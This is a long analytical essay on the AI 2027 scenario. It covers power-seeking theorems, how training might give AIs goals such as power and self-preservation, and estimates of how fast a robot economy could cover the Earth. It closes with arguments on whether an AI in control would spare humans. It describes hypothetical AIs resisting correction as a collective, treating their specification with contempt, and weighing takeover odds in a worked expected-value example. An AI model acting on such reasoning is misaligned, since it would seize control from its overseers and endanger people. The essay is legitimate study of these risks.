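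In the simplest case, an agent that allows itself to be shut down ends in outcome A, while one that stays on can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, so each has a one in four chance of being the best. Staying on is the right choice unless A is the best, so it is right in three quarters of cases. If staying on led to a choice of *n* outcomes, it would be right in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 99 per cent for 99 outcomes.

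The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on A in six of them. The general theorem shuffles rewards in the same way. If one action keeps open a copy of every future the other action offers, and more besides, it is at least as good for most ways of shuffling the rewards. The version about shutdown applies to agents that give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, so the theorem shares Bostrom's condition about long-range goals.

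"Power" in the theorem is the average value an agent could obtain from its position across the possible rewards. In the example, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and staying on is worth 0.75. A note in *AI 2027* similarly uses the word for an increased ability to accomplish many possible goals, such as when an AI secures extra chips. Power in this sense doesn't have to be power over anybody, so carrying a spare tyre gives a driver more of it.

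### From useful to seized

The theorem is correct, but it is about the number of possible rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. If a developer gives shutting down a reward of 2 and no other outcome can exceed 1, an agent that maximises reward will shut down every time. Such rewards are rare among all possible rewards, but that doesn't make them hard for a developer to choose.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the informal thesis with similar tools in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Random desires include desires for a world with fewer factories as well as for one with more. Gallow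 concluded that these results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity.

Turner has become one of the critics. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the finished network need not have reward as a goal. A theorem about the best way to maximise a reward may therefore be a poor guide to a network trained with that reward. Turner has since worried that the 2021 paper misleads people who treat optimal behaviour as a forecast of what training will produce.

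Researchers have replied to this. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the result doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, and holds for many kinds of decision-maker that can be pointed at different goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only the goals that would have scored equally well in training, rather than a random draw from all possible rewards. These goals can differ in new situations, and if the agent then faces a choice about shutdown, most of them are better served by avoiding it. The proof assumes that training produces an agent with one of these goals, and that each is roughly equally likely. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the second is doubtful if developers train the agent directly to accept shutdown.

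Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) comes closest to settling what the theory can predict. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but points out that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, a thousand more chips and an ally in the Senate are useful for different things. This is less of a problem when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would give it both.

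Whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover depends on both its chance of success and how much it values additional resources. Suppose an AI could either peacefully obtain 1 per cent of the world's resources or attempt a takeover, with an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If it values each further unit of resources as much as the last, the attempt is worth 50 times as much as peace. But if 1 per cent of the world's resources would already give it 99 per cent of everything it could want, peace is worth 0.99 and the attempt only 0.5. This second AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent.

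The misaligned AIs in the 2026 scenario follow this logic when they bargain rather than start a fight they have a 10 per cent chance of winning. By contrast, Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* has almost nothing to fear by 2030. In that position, even a nearly satisfied AI might take the rest if it cared about nothing else, though a slight concern for people might be enough to stop it.

The theory therefore predicts that an AI with a lasting goal that more resources would always help it achieve has reason to take over once it can do so safely, unless it also cares about something a takeover would damage. The theory mostly leaves open how an AI would come to have such a goal.

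### How training could produce such goals

*AI 2027* offers an explanation that starts with a reasonably well-behaved AI. The company first trains a network to predict text from the internet, which teaches it to imitate all sorts of writers. It then successfully trains the network to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The problems begin in the next stage, when the AI gets high scores for completing long and difficult tasks.

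An AI completes more tasks if it finds things out before acting, secures extra computing power, or impresses the people and AIs who grade it. At first it does these things to be a better assistant. But reasoning through that purpose each time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The AI then seeks knowledge and resources for their own sake. Its idea of honesty also changes, until it no longer considers a convenient turn of phrase a lie.

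Turner doubts the theorem, but he has written about how this kind of power-seeking could arise, and *AI 2027* refers readers to his account. It avoids some of the objections to the older argument because the AI doesn't have to maximise anything or work out from first principles that power is useful. It only has to repeat what worked in training. The account's weakness is that other habits also work. In *AI Goals Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on goals, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) himself asks why the AI wouldn't learn the goals its developers intended, since those would also have earned high scores.

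The goal a network acquires depends on what that kind of network learns most easily, and Kokotajlo describes predicting this as more an art than a science, "if even that". He mentions a small network that learned to head for the top right corner of a maze because the cheese had always been there. He also uses humans as an example. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and their brains learn from internal rewards, but most people care more about things like reputation, careers, honesty and making the world better. A learning process can therefore produce goals nobody would have predicted from what it rewards. This doesn't show that an AI will come to love power, since the goals people acquired also include honesty.

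By September 2027 in the story, Agent-4's central drives are mostly dull, such as writing code that works and budgeting computing power well. It has also developed curiosity and a drive to gain power, because both kept helping giant teams of Agent-4 copies succeed.

Single copies of Agent-4 don't resist being shut down. Shutdowns are routine in research, and a copy that resisted would disrupt the work. The collective, however, tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that for software, the survival of a goal may matter more than that of any particular copy, and it is unlike Omohundro's example of a robot that guards its plug.

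*AI 2027* explains the collective's behaviour by comparing it to companies and bureaucracies, which seek to grow because growth helps with everything else they want and because those that don't grow tend to lose out to others. The first reason applies easily to a team of AIs. The second requires something like a market, in which groups of copies compete during training or at work and the ones that expand are kept and imitated. This could happen to some extent in the scenario, where the collective goes through about a decade's worth of history in two months and ideas spread and change within it. But a developer has much more control over competition between its AIs than any government has over competition between companies, and could reward teams that finish the job with fewer resources.

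Agent-4's muddled drives do not yet amount to a plan to cover the planet with factories. That plan emerges through Agent-5, whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the two AIs want different things, and Agent-4 still needs to do a lot of "soul-searching" about its own goals.

The theory fits this part of the story best. Turner's theorem describes an outside observer who doesn't know what an agent wants, and Agent-4 doesn't fully know its own goals either. It therefore has good reason to choose whatever would be useful under most of the goals it might eventually settle on, and power is the natural candidate. Agent-4, whose own goals are untidy, deliberately creates a single-minded AI of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom worried about.

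Agent-4 might have built a more cautious successor if it had been unsure of its goals and had given some weight to honesty or to its makers' wishes. But by this point in the story it regards the Spec much as some chief executives regard industry regulations, and that attitude comes from the earlier stages of training.

### How sure the authors are

Kokotajlo sorts the goals that an AI like Agent-3 might have into six groups. Three of the authors then estimated how likely each group was to feature prominently in a true account of what drives the AI. Their estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because an AI can have several goals at once.

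| What the AI pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, including power and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland wrote the story together, but they disagree a great deal about what an AI would come to want. Kokotajlo gives the pursuit of reward ten times the credence that Larsen does. Lifland sees a 40 per cent chance that the developers' intentions will feature prominently in the AI's goals, so he does not regard failure as certain. The row that contains power and knowledge also contains odd but harmless goals, such as making a score counter go up, which an AI might like because it once trained on video games.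 Kokotajlo notes that goals like power are rather specific compared with the other stand-in goals an AI might learn.

All three also think it 80 or 90 per cent likely that the AI has different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a company that pursues profit until a disaster happens nearby, and then puts everything else aside to help. He expects that some AIs might have stable goals only in familiar situations and behave unpredictably, though still very competently, outside them. Control over the whole world would be an unfamiliar situation. He also warns that thinking of an AI as a maximiser encourages people to overlook principles, such as keeping promises, that limit what an agent will do for its goals.

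In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained how the team had chosen the AI's goals. They didn't know the answer, so they wrote out the hypotheses, put what seemed most likely into the story, and worked through the stages at a whiteboard. Lifland recalled giving the goal they depicted, an AI that comes to want the usual instrumental goals for their own sake, a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%". He said any specific goal would have got a low number because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict.

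That figure is not the chance that an AI would seek power. If instrumental convergence is right, an AI with a quite different goal could behave in much the same way, so the scenario could still hold even if its guess about the goal is wrong. But this applies only to goals that are far-reaching and give no weight to people. The table doesn't separate those goals from the rest, since a distorted version of the Spec might still include much concern for human beings.

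The team's assumption that alignment fails is less well supported than its forecasts of computing power. Lifland told AXRP that it probably reflected what the typical member of the team believed at the outset, and that he was "generally confused" about the chances of alignment going well. He would like a model that starts with the goals a given training process could plausibly produce and then estimates how far testing and retraining narrow them down. He has tried a very simple version, but doesn't think a more elaborate one would be much use until someone finds a good way to estimate the chance that an AI is misaligned at each step.

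## How fast automated industry could spread over the Earth

An economy can build another factory in a year or two, but it can't make the workers to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats this as the main limit on physical growth. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. Robots that could do all physical work would remove this limit. They would build factories that made more robots, and this robot economy would grow as fast as it could copy itself. If the robots also got better and cheaper, each doubling would be quicker than the last. People who study this possibility call it an industrial explosion.

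Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the spread of automated industry into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which raises output until people are working about as well as they can. In the second, machines that can reproduce without human labour take over the work. In the third, machines build things atom by atom. Workers in the zones in *AI 2027* follow instructions from their phones and glasses, which is an example of the first phase, and most of the rest of that story belongs to the second. Sable's molecular factories belong to the third.

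Davidson and MacAskill think the case for runaway self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A factory that copies itself adds machines, workers and power together, whereas a smarter program still has to run on existing chips. But factories take much longer to copy than programs do, and how fast industry could spread depends on how much longer.

### How long one doubling takes

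The crudest estimate divides the cost of a factory by the value of what it makes in a year. A factory that costs two years of its own output would take two years to pay for a copy of itself. If the owner immediately reinvests the earnings in new machines, and those start earning as soon as they arrive, growth compounds and the doubling time falls to about 1.4 years. These times are too short because output includes the value of supplies, such as the steel and electronics a carmaker buys, and money paid to suppliers can't be reinvested. If half the factory's revenue goes on supplies, it needs four years to pay for the copy.

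*AI 2027* makes a similar estimate using weight. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. Judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, the factory probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight every year. This shows that industry can process material quickly, but it doesn't mean the factory could copy itself in a year, because it makes cars rather than factory parts and doesn't smelt its own steel or generate its own power.

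Robots seem to pay for themselves even faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical account of the kind of model Binder uses, values human labour at $30 an hour. At that rate, a robot that worked nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year would do about $260,000 worth of work. It would earn back a price of $100,000 in under five months, or $30,000 in about six weeks. Binder mentions that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, though its abilities fall well short of what this calculation assumes.

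Doubling the number of robots in a factory won't double what it makes if they have to share the same machine tools, so the robot economy must also double its tools, buildings, mines and power stations.

Binder counts all of these together. He uses tables in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel America would need in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In simplified form, the calculation is:

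*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is what the industries use up in supplying one another, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Kx* is the equipment they need to produce *x*. Everything left over becomes new equipment, which lets the economy grow at the rate *g*. Suppose there were only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output used up 50 cents of supplies, wore out 10 cents of equipment and needed 70 cents of equipment in place. That would leave 40 cents to invest. The growth rate would be 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 a year, and the economy would double every 1.2 years.

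With the real tables, the answer depends on how many hours a week the plants run and how many complications the model includes. These are the doubling times in years, with each row adding something to the row above:

| What the model includes | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and free computing | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
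| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A year is therefore a reasonable round number for an economy that reinvests everything, and two years for one that also supports people well. A coarser calculation, with free labour, gives 1.0 years for France and 1.8 for Germany, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to America.

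The speed of the spread depends on the price of robots more than Binder's article suggests. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. In the technical account, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with emergency working hours, and from 1.2 to 2.1 years with the hours that plants keep today. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the slowdown would be enough to undermine a scenario with a tight timetable.

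### The first few years

All these figures describe an economy already arranged for growth, which the American economy is not. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mixture, and construction would have to rise from about 5 per cent to 20. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* looks for the quickest way to make this change without lowering anyone's living standards.

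In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now. Energy output grows slowest because power stations are expensive and the country already has many. Energy output is also the best single measure of the economy's overall size. With plants running round the clock, it doubles in 2.4 years, or about four years with construction time included. If half of output goes to consumption and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

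*AI 2027* has its zones running much sooner, based on a comparison with the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, finished its first bombers in the autumn of 1942, and was building roughly one an hour by 1944. At the fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes, the roughly three years from bare ground to full output would shrink to about seven months. *AI 2027* considers this estimate reasonable, even allowing for bottlenecks, but very uncertain.

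The wartime comparison is better evidence for a fast start than for continued doubling, because conversion changes what existing factories and power stations are used for, and an economy can do that only once. *AI 2027* predicts that the young robot economy will gain hugely from buying and cannibalising what humans have already built. In the transition model, however, repurposing old equipment and buildings brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most, because people are using most of them, and much of the rest is housing and shops.

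These claims are compatible. Buying up car plants could make a tiny robot industry many times larger while hardly changing the country's energy supply. But an industry that grows by taking over existing plants isn't yet covering new land, and it can't cover much of the Earth until total industry grows.

The number of robots is a less serious obstacle. In the transition model, it reaches 20 million around the fourth year. A 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, cited as a check on this figure, found that factories could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The rate in *AI 2027*, a million a month or 12 million a year, is within that range, but it comes more than a year earlier and within about a year of Agent-5's release.

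### If the machines improve

Binder's model deliberately holds technology fixed to show that explosive growth doesn't need inventions beyond full automation. Superintelligent engineers would presumably improve the technology. As manufacturers gain experience, their cost per unit tends to fall by a fairly steady fraction each time the total number of units they have made doubles.

Suppose every three doublings of the robot economy halve the cost of copying it, and so halve the time it takes to double. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the two after that take three months each. These eight doublings multiply the economy by 256 in five years, instead of the eight years they would take at the original pace.

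The time required depends heavily on how quickly the machines improve. The eight doublings take six and a half years if costs halve every five doublings, but just under two years if costs halve with every doubling. Past industries have differed at least this much in how quickly they improved, with computer chips improving exceptionally fast, and nobody has data on an economy that builds itself. The formula must also fail at some point, because with costs halving every three doublings it gives an infinitely large economy after six years. Some physical limit must slow growth before then.

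The speed at which animals reproduce suggests how fast complicated machines might one day do the same. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical economy of superintelligently designed algae that grows ten thousand times as fast as today's economy, doubling about every 18 hours.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that physical things can double in days, as fruit flies do, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Flies eat food that other organisms have already made and produce only more flies, whereas a robot economy has to turn rock and sunlight into chips, motors and furnaces. But evolution didn't select animals for building factories, so the fastest-breeding ones don't set a strict limit on how fast industry could double. The comparison makes a doubling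 time of weeks conceivable, with technology nobody has, but doesn't show how long that technology would take to develop.

### Room on the land

Each square metre of land receives about 185 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather. A solar panel that converts a fifth of that to electricity would produce an average of 37 watts per square metre. Covering all of the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres, with such panels would produce roughly 5,500 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). That is about 275 times the roughly 20 terawatts people use today from all energy sources, so energy use would have to double about eight times to reach it.

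When something grows by doubling, most of the space stays empty until very near the end. Three doublings before the panels cover all the land, they cover an eighth of it. If each doubling takes a year, people then have three years to notice that the panels are on course to cover the rest. In the example with improving machines, the panels cover the last seven eighths of the land in a single year.

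With today's production methods, the process would take much longer than the five years in that example. The first two doublings would take six or seven years if people kept consuming half of what the economy made. Binder thinks that an economy running on electricity instead of fossil fuels would then double in closer to two years than one. Six more doublings at that pace would bring the total to between fifteen and twenty years. So even without new technology, such an economy could in principle run out of land within a generation, if it had enough materials and somebody wanted it to keep growing.

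Metals don't appear to slow the early doublings much. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become far more expensive without much effect on the rest of the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is more of a problem. Building four times today's stock of equipment and buildings would use up most of what is left, so the economy would have to electrify. At the costs expected for 2030, and ignoring construction delays, solar power with batteries would allow a doubling about every 18 months, and nuclear power would be slightly faster.

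But these mineral estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, which is little more than three doublings. By then, the copper ore being mined would be only about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Eight doublings at today's rate of use would need around 200 billion tonnes of copper, but geologists think deposits worth mining hold only 5 or 6 billion. The robot economy would have to use aluminium for its wiring, which requires thicker cables and bulkier motors but makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. A shortage of metal therefore doesn't obviously rule out covering the planet, though the later doublings would need different machines from the ones in Binder's tables.

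Heat could also become a limit. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear reactors, including fusion reactors, add new heat. If reactors produced 2,000 terawatts, they would add about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a similar effect, and would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. A nuclear-powered robot economy would reach 2,000 terawatts in fewer than seven doublings from today's energy use, and two more doublings would quadruple the heating.

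So nuclear power could save land and still make the planet very hard for people to live on, even if the AI meant them no harm. Solar power carries some of the same risk. *AI 2027* puts panels on the icecaps, where they would absorb sunlight that the ice mostly reflects.

### Checking AI 2027 against its own figures

*AI 2027* measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and assumes that today's economy doubles every twenty years. An economy that grew one order of magnitude faster would double every two years, and one that grew two orders faster would double about every ten weeks. The robot economy in the story grows about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's, so it doubles every 20/10^1.5, or 0.63, years, a little under eight months.

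This is quicker than most of Binder's figures, but not drastically. An economy that reinvested everything and never stopped its machines would take about nine months with today's methods. The story also has superintelligent engineers and an ordinary economy to buy from. Judged only on its growth rate, *AI 2027* is optimistic about the start and fairly conservative after that.

However, the scenario's growth rate is too slow for the expansion it describes. The robot economy makes a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. In those roughly fifteen months, the economy would double just under twice, growing about fourfold.

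Fourfold growth could fill the zones, depending on the size governments set for them. A zone 100 kilometres square, completely covered in solar panels, would produce about 0.37 terawatts on average, nearly as much as all the electricity the United States uses. An early robot economy could be substantial and still fit into a few such zones.

The ocean is much too big for this. Covering even a tenth of it with panels would yield about 1,300 terawatts, roughly 67 times the world's present energy use. If the robot economy had grown only fourfold to get there, then at the end of 2028 it would already have been using 17 times as much energy as humanity uses now. There would also be too few robots. A million robots a month, growing at the stated rate, would make about 40 million by early 2030. If each did the work of four people by working around the clock, they would equal a workforce about the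 size of America's, which couldn't build over a tenth of the ocean in a little over a year.

The claim may only be that floating factories are scattered widely across the sea. But that would leave plenty of room for more, so it is less clear why the AI would run short of space and turn to the land where people live. The same problem comes up about three months later, when the AI loses patience with building around people. At the stated rate, the economy would have grown by only about 30 per cent by then.

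For the robot economy to grow from 1 terawatt to the 1,300 needed for a tenth of the ocean, it would have to double more than ten times in fifteen months, or about once every six weeks. Ordinary solar panels couldn't support that. They take very roughly a year to generate as much energy as went into making them, though less in sunny places. Even if all their energy went into making more panels, with nothing left for robots or chips, the number of panels would take about eight months to double.

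Doubling every six weeks would therefore require new technology. Some speedup may be possible even with a fairly simple design. Epoch AI reports that Binder has designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks. But this covers only power, and the industry that makes chips and robots would have to keep up.

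Covering the Earth with industry by the story's dates would therefore be hard unless the AI invents a much faster way of building during 2029. Otherwise, it would probably take at least several more years, during which most of the Earth would still have no industry on it.

### Ships, chips and barnacles

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) doubts that intelligence could shorten the schedule this much. Kaveh thinks takeover scenarios treat the physical world too much like a computer to be hacked or a chessboard on which the better player always finds a way. Kaveh argues that hauling the material for a machine civilisation across the globe would take a long time, whoever is in charge.

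The ocean example supports Kaveh's position. At about 10 kilograms per square metre, enough solar panels to cover a tenth of the ocean would weigh around 360 billion tonnes. The world's ships carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so delivering the panels would take thirty years at today's capacity, even if the ships carried nothing else.

An expanding robot economy could build more ships, and it could avoid many journeys by making panels near the raw materials. *AI 2027* expects it to rely on human mines at first. Later, it would use new deposits found by superintelligences, robots they had developed to mine the seabed, and better ways of processing ore. These are sensible reasons to think the materials would not run out, but they are less convincing about speed, because each new mine or chemical process would take time to build and get working.

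In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer George Hotz (geohot) makes a more practical version of the complaint in response to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That report includes a picture of a datacentre in the ocean, and Hotz asks whether anyone considered the barnacles. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. In his experience, suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after twenty minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them. The cheap boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make. He considers all of these problems manageable, but says that human speed usually isn't what causes the delay.

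A three-week voyage would not much slow an economy that doubles in a year. Binder's model already includes delays of this kind. In the technical account, if buildings take an extra six months to come into use and equipment takes about five weeks, growth under emergency working slows from 0.79 to 0.66 a year, so the economy doubles in a little over a year instead of just under one. Large construction projects can also be quick. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

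The same delays matter far more when everything else is fast. If the economy doubles every six weeks and a chip takes three months to make, the economy quadruples while the chip is being made. Chip factories would have to start making enough chips for an economy four times its current size. This would take up a much larger share of current resources, which would slow growth. The AI could avoid this only by making chips faster or needing fewer of them.

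The economy in Binder's model is also much better organised than Hotz's warehouse. Its planner chooses the best possible investment at every moment, and no part arrives broken. An AI that coordinated every factory might get closer to this ideal than people do, but it would still have to find many faults by building things and watching them fail. This wouldn't be too hard in an economy that copied familiar machines, since engineers have already found most of their faults. An economy that doubled every few weeks would have to rely on machines nobody had built before, so it would have to find more faults in less time.

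Epoch AI thinks far too few people have tried to estimate how long such learning would take. Researchers have studied how capable AIs might become, but have rarely asked how hard it would be for those AIs to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI suggests choosing a technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. This kind of work can succeed long before the technology exists. In 1903, four decades before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The estimate that industry could double in a year or two is based on a real calculation, but the estimate of weeks will rest mostly on analogy until someone does similar work for fast self-copying factories.

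### The economists' doubts

Many economists don't expect even the slower kind of explosion soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say AI is becoming more capable extremely quickly, but call annual growth above 10 per cent in the next 10–15 years "extremely unlikely". They think 4–5 per cent is more reasonable, and have bet that US income per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

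They suggest thinking about how much richer people will be, instead of how fast the economy will grow. Annual growth of 4.7 per cent would double income in fifteen years, and growth of 16.6 per cent would multiply it by ten. Doubling every year for fifteen years would multiply it by more than 32,000. If energy use rose as much, it would exceed the energy of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, so a robot economy growing at that rate would have to stop growing or expand beyond the Earth within about thirteen years.

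Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce a growth explosion once machines replace labour. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic models, likewise found that growth typically speeds up when AI lets capital "self-replicate". But Moll and Imas doubt that all the necessary conditions will hold in practice. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI would have to automate research too. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines made, and firms would have to find enough customers to justify investing. Cyberattacks would have to remain rare or harmless enough not to destroy the gains.

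Binder's calculation doesn't depend on some of these conditions because it measures physical output rather than GDP. If robots make steel and houses almost free while haircuts become expensive, GDP could grow slowly even as factories spread rapidly. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which full automation causes growth that is explosive in any ordinary sense, yet real GDP growth falls. The number of solar panels matters more than their price in estimating how much land industry would cover. The calculation also doesn't require automated research, since it assumes no inventions beyond automation itself.

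The need for fast and thorough automation is harder to avoid. Binder answers that a few tasks that robots couldn't do wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good reply for the early growth, but twentyfold growth is only a little more than four doublings, and covering the land takes eight. The robots would therefore have to learn the remaining tasks along the way, as Binder expects they would.

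Whether anyone would pay for the expansion depends on who decides. A private company needs customers, but governments in an arms race will pay for factories that make weapons and more factories. Investors also sometimes spend before demand appears. *Green Energy, AI and Planning* (Jayadev and Mason, 2026) reports that four companies were expected to spend more than $1.5 trillion on new datacentres in the coming year, equal to a quarter of all US fixed investment. It argues that neither this boom nor the one in renewable energy is a response to market demand. The spending shows that investors will commit large sums to a technology they believe in, but it isn't evidence that robots can yet build the datacentres.

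By 2029 in *AI 2027*, the AI directs much of the economy and wants factories for its own purposes, so a lack of customers no longer limits growth. Before then, the AI needs people to want the factories too. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People would therefore have good reason to support the first three or four doublings of output, and perhaps another one or two if they came to want custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Their reasons for wanting the last few doublings, which would cover most of the land, are much less obvious, unless their governments were competing with each other or the AI had persuaded them.

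## Whether an AI in full control would let people live

Even without new technology, a robot economy that nobody stopped could expand onto the land where people live within a generation. If the AI running it controls the weapons, the factories and the money, and people can't switch it off, their survival depends on what the AI wants and how much trouble it would be to keep them alive.

### If the AI doesn't care at all

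People need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines can do without most of this, and an AI that built as fast as it could would probably ruin much of it. People have wiped out other species in the same way without meaning them harm. When a farmer drains a marsh to make a field, the frogs that live there die.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the argument in economic terms. A good called C stands for whatever keeps people alive, and the AI maximises a different good, C†, such as paperclips. Both take energy and materials to make, so an AI that values only C† will use all of them to make it and leave nothing for C. The AI doesn't have to be hostile or conscious for this to happen.

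Nate Soares of MIRI makes the case at more length in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Such an AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because there is more energy elsewhere, since it could take both. It might burn living things as fuel. It might also surround the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth.

Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning all the plants and animals on land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That gain is small, but it would be reason enough for an AI to kill them if it had no reason to spare them.

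The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who disputed much of the post in its comments, thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. The waste heat from a few thousand terawatts of reactors would also be dangerous long before anyone could enclose the sun.

Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the car arrived. Most of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Cows are still numerous, he suggests, because nobody can yet make anything more useful out of what a cow is made of. On this view, a weaker species survives if the stronger one finds it useful or likes it. People would be of very little use to superintelligent machines, so their survival would depend mostly on whether the machines liked them.

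People spend money to protect species they have no use for. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay far more to protect the environment, or even to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Still, many species died out when saving them would have been cheap, often because nobody was thinking about them.

### The price of sparing people

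Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, agrees that if an AI had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. But he thinks even a very weak reason could be enough to save them, because keeping them alive would take so little of the AI's resources.

For the AI, the main drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay in its expansion. It could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then carry on. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

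Delaying its expansion to let people live would matter little to a patient AI. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that starts late can settle slightly less of it. If those galaxies became unreachable at a steady rate over 10 billion years, the AI would lose one part in 10 billion by waiting a year, and about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. Greenblatt says the loss is probably well below a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach, and Christiano guesses it is between a billionth and a trillionth.

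How much of its resources an AI would need to keep people alive depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks even leaving the whole Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and scanning their brains and keeping only the copies might take a trillionth. An AI that barely cared about people might therefore choose something most of them would consider a catastrophe, or simply death.

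### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that people won't be safe just because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Likewise, an AI building a Dyson sphere would lose a tiny amount of energy by leaving a gap for the Earth, so it would need a reason to leave one.

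This is a good answer to people who rely on the size of the solar system. It doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to leave the gap, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it does. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky says almost everything depends on whether he wants to. He also gives a figure that makes sparing people look easier. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

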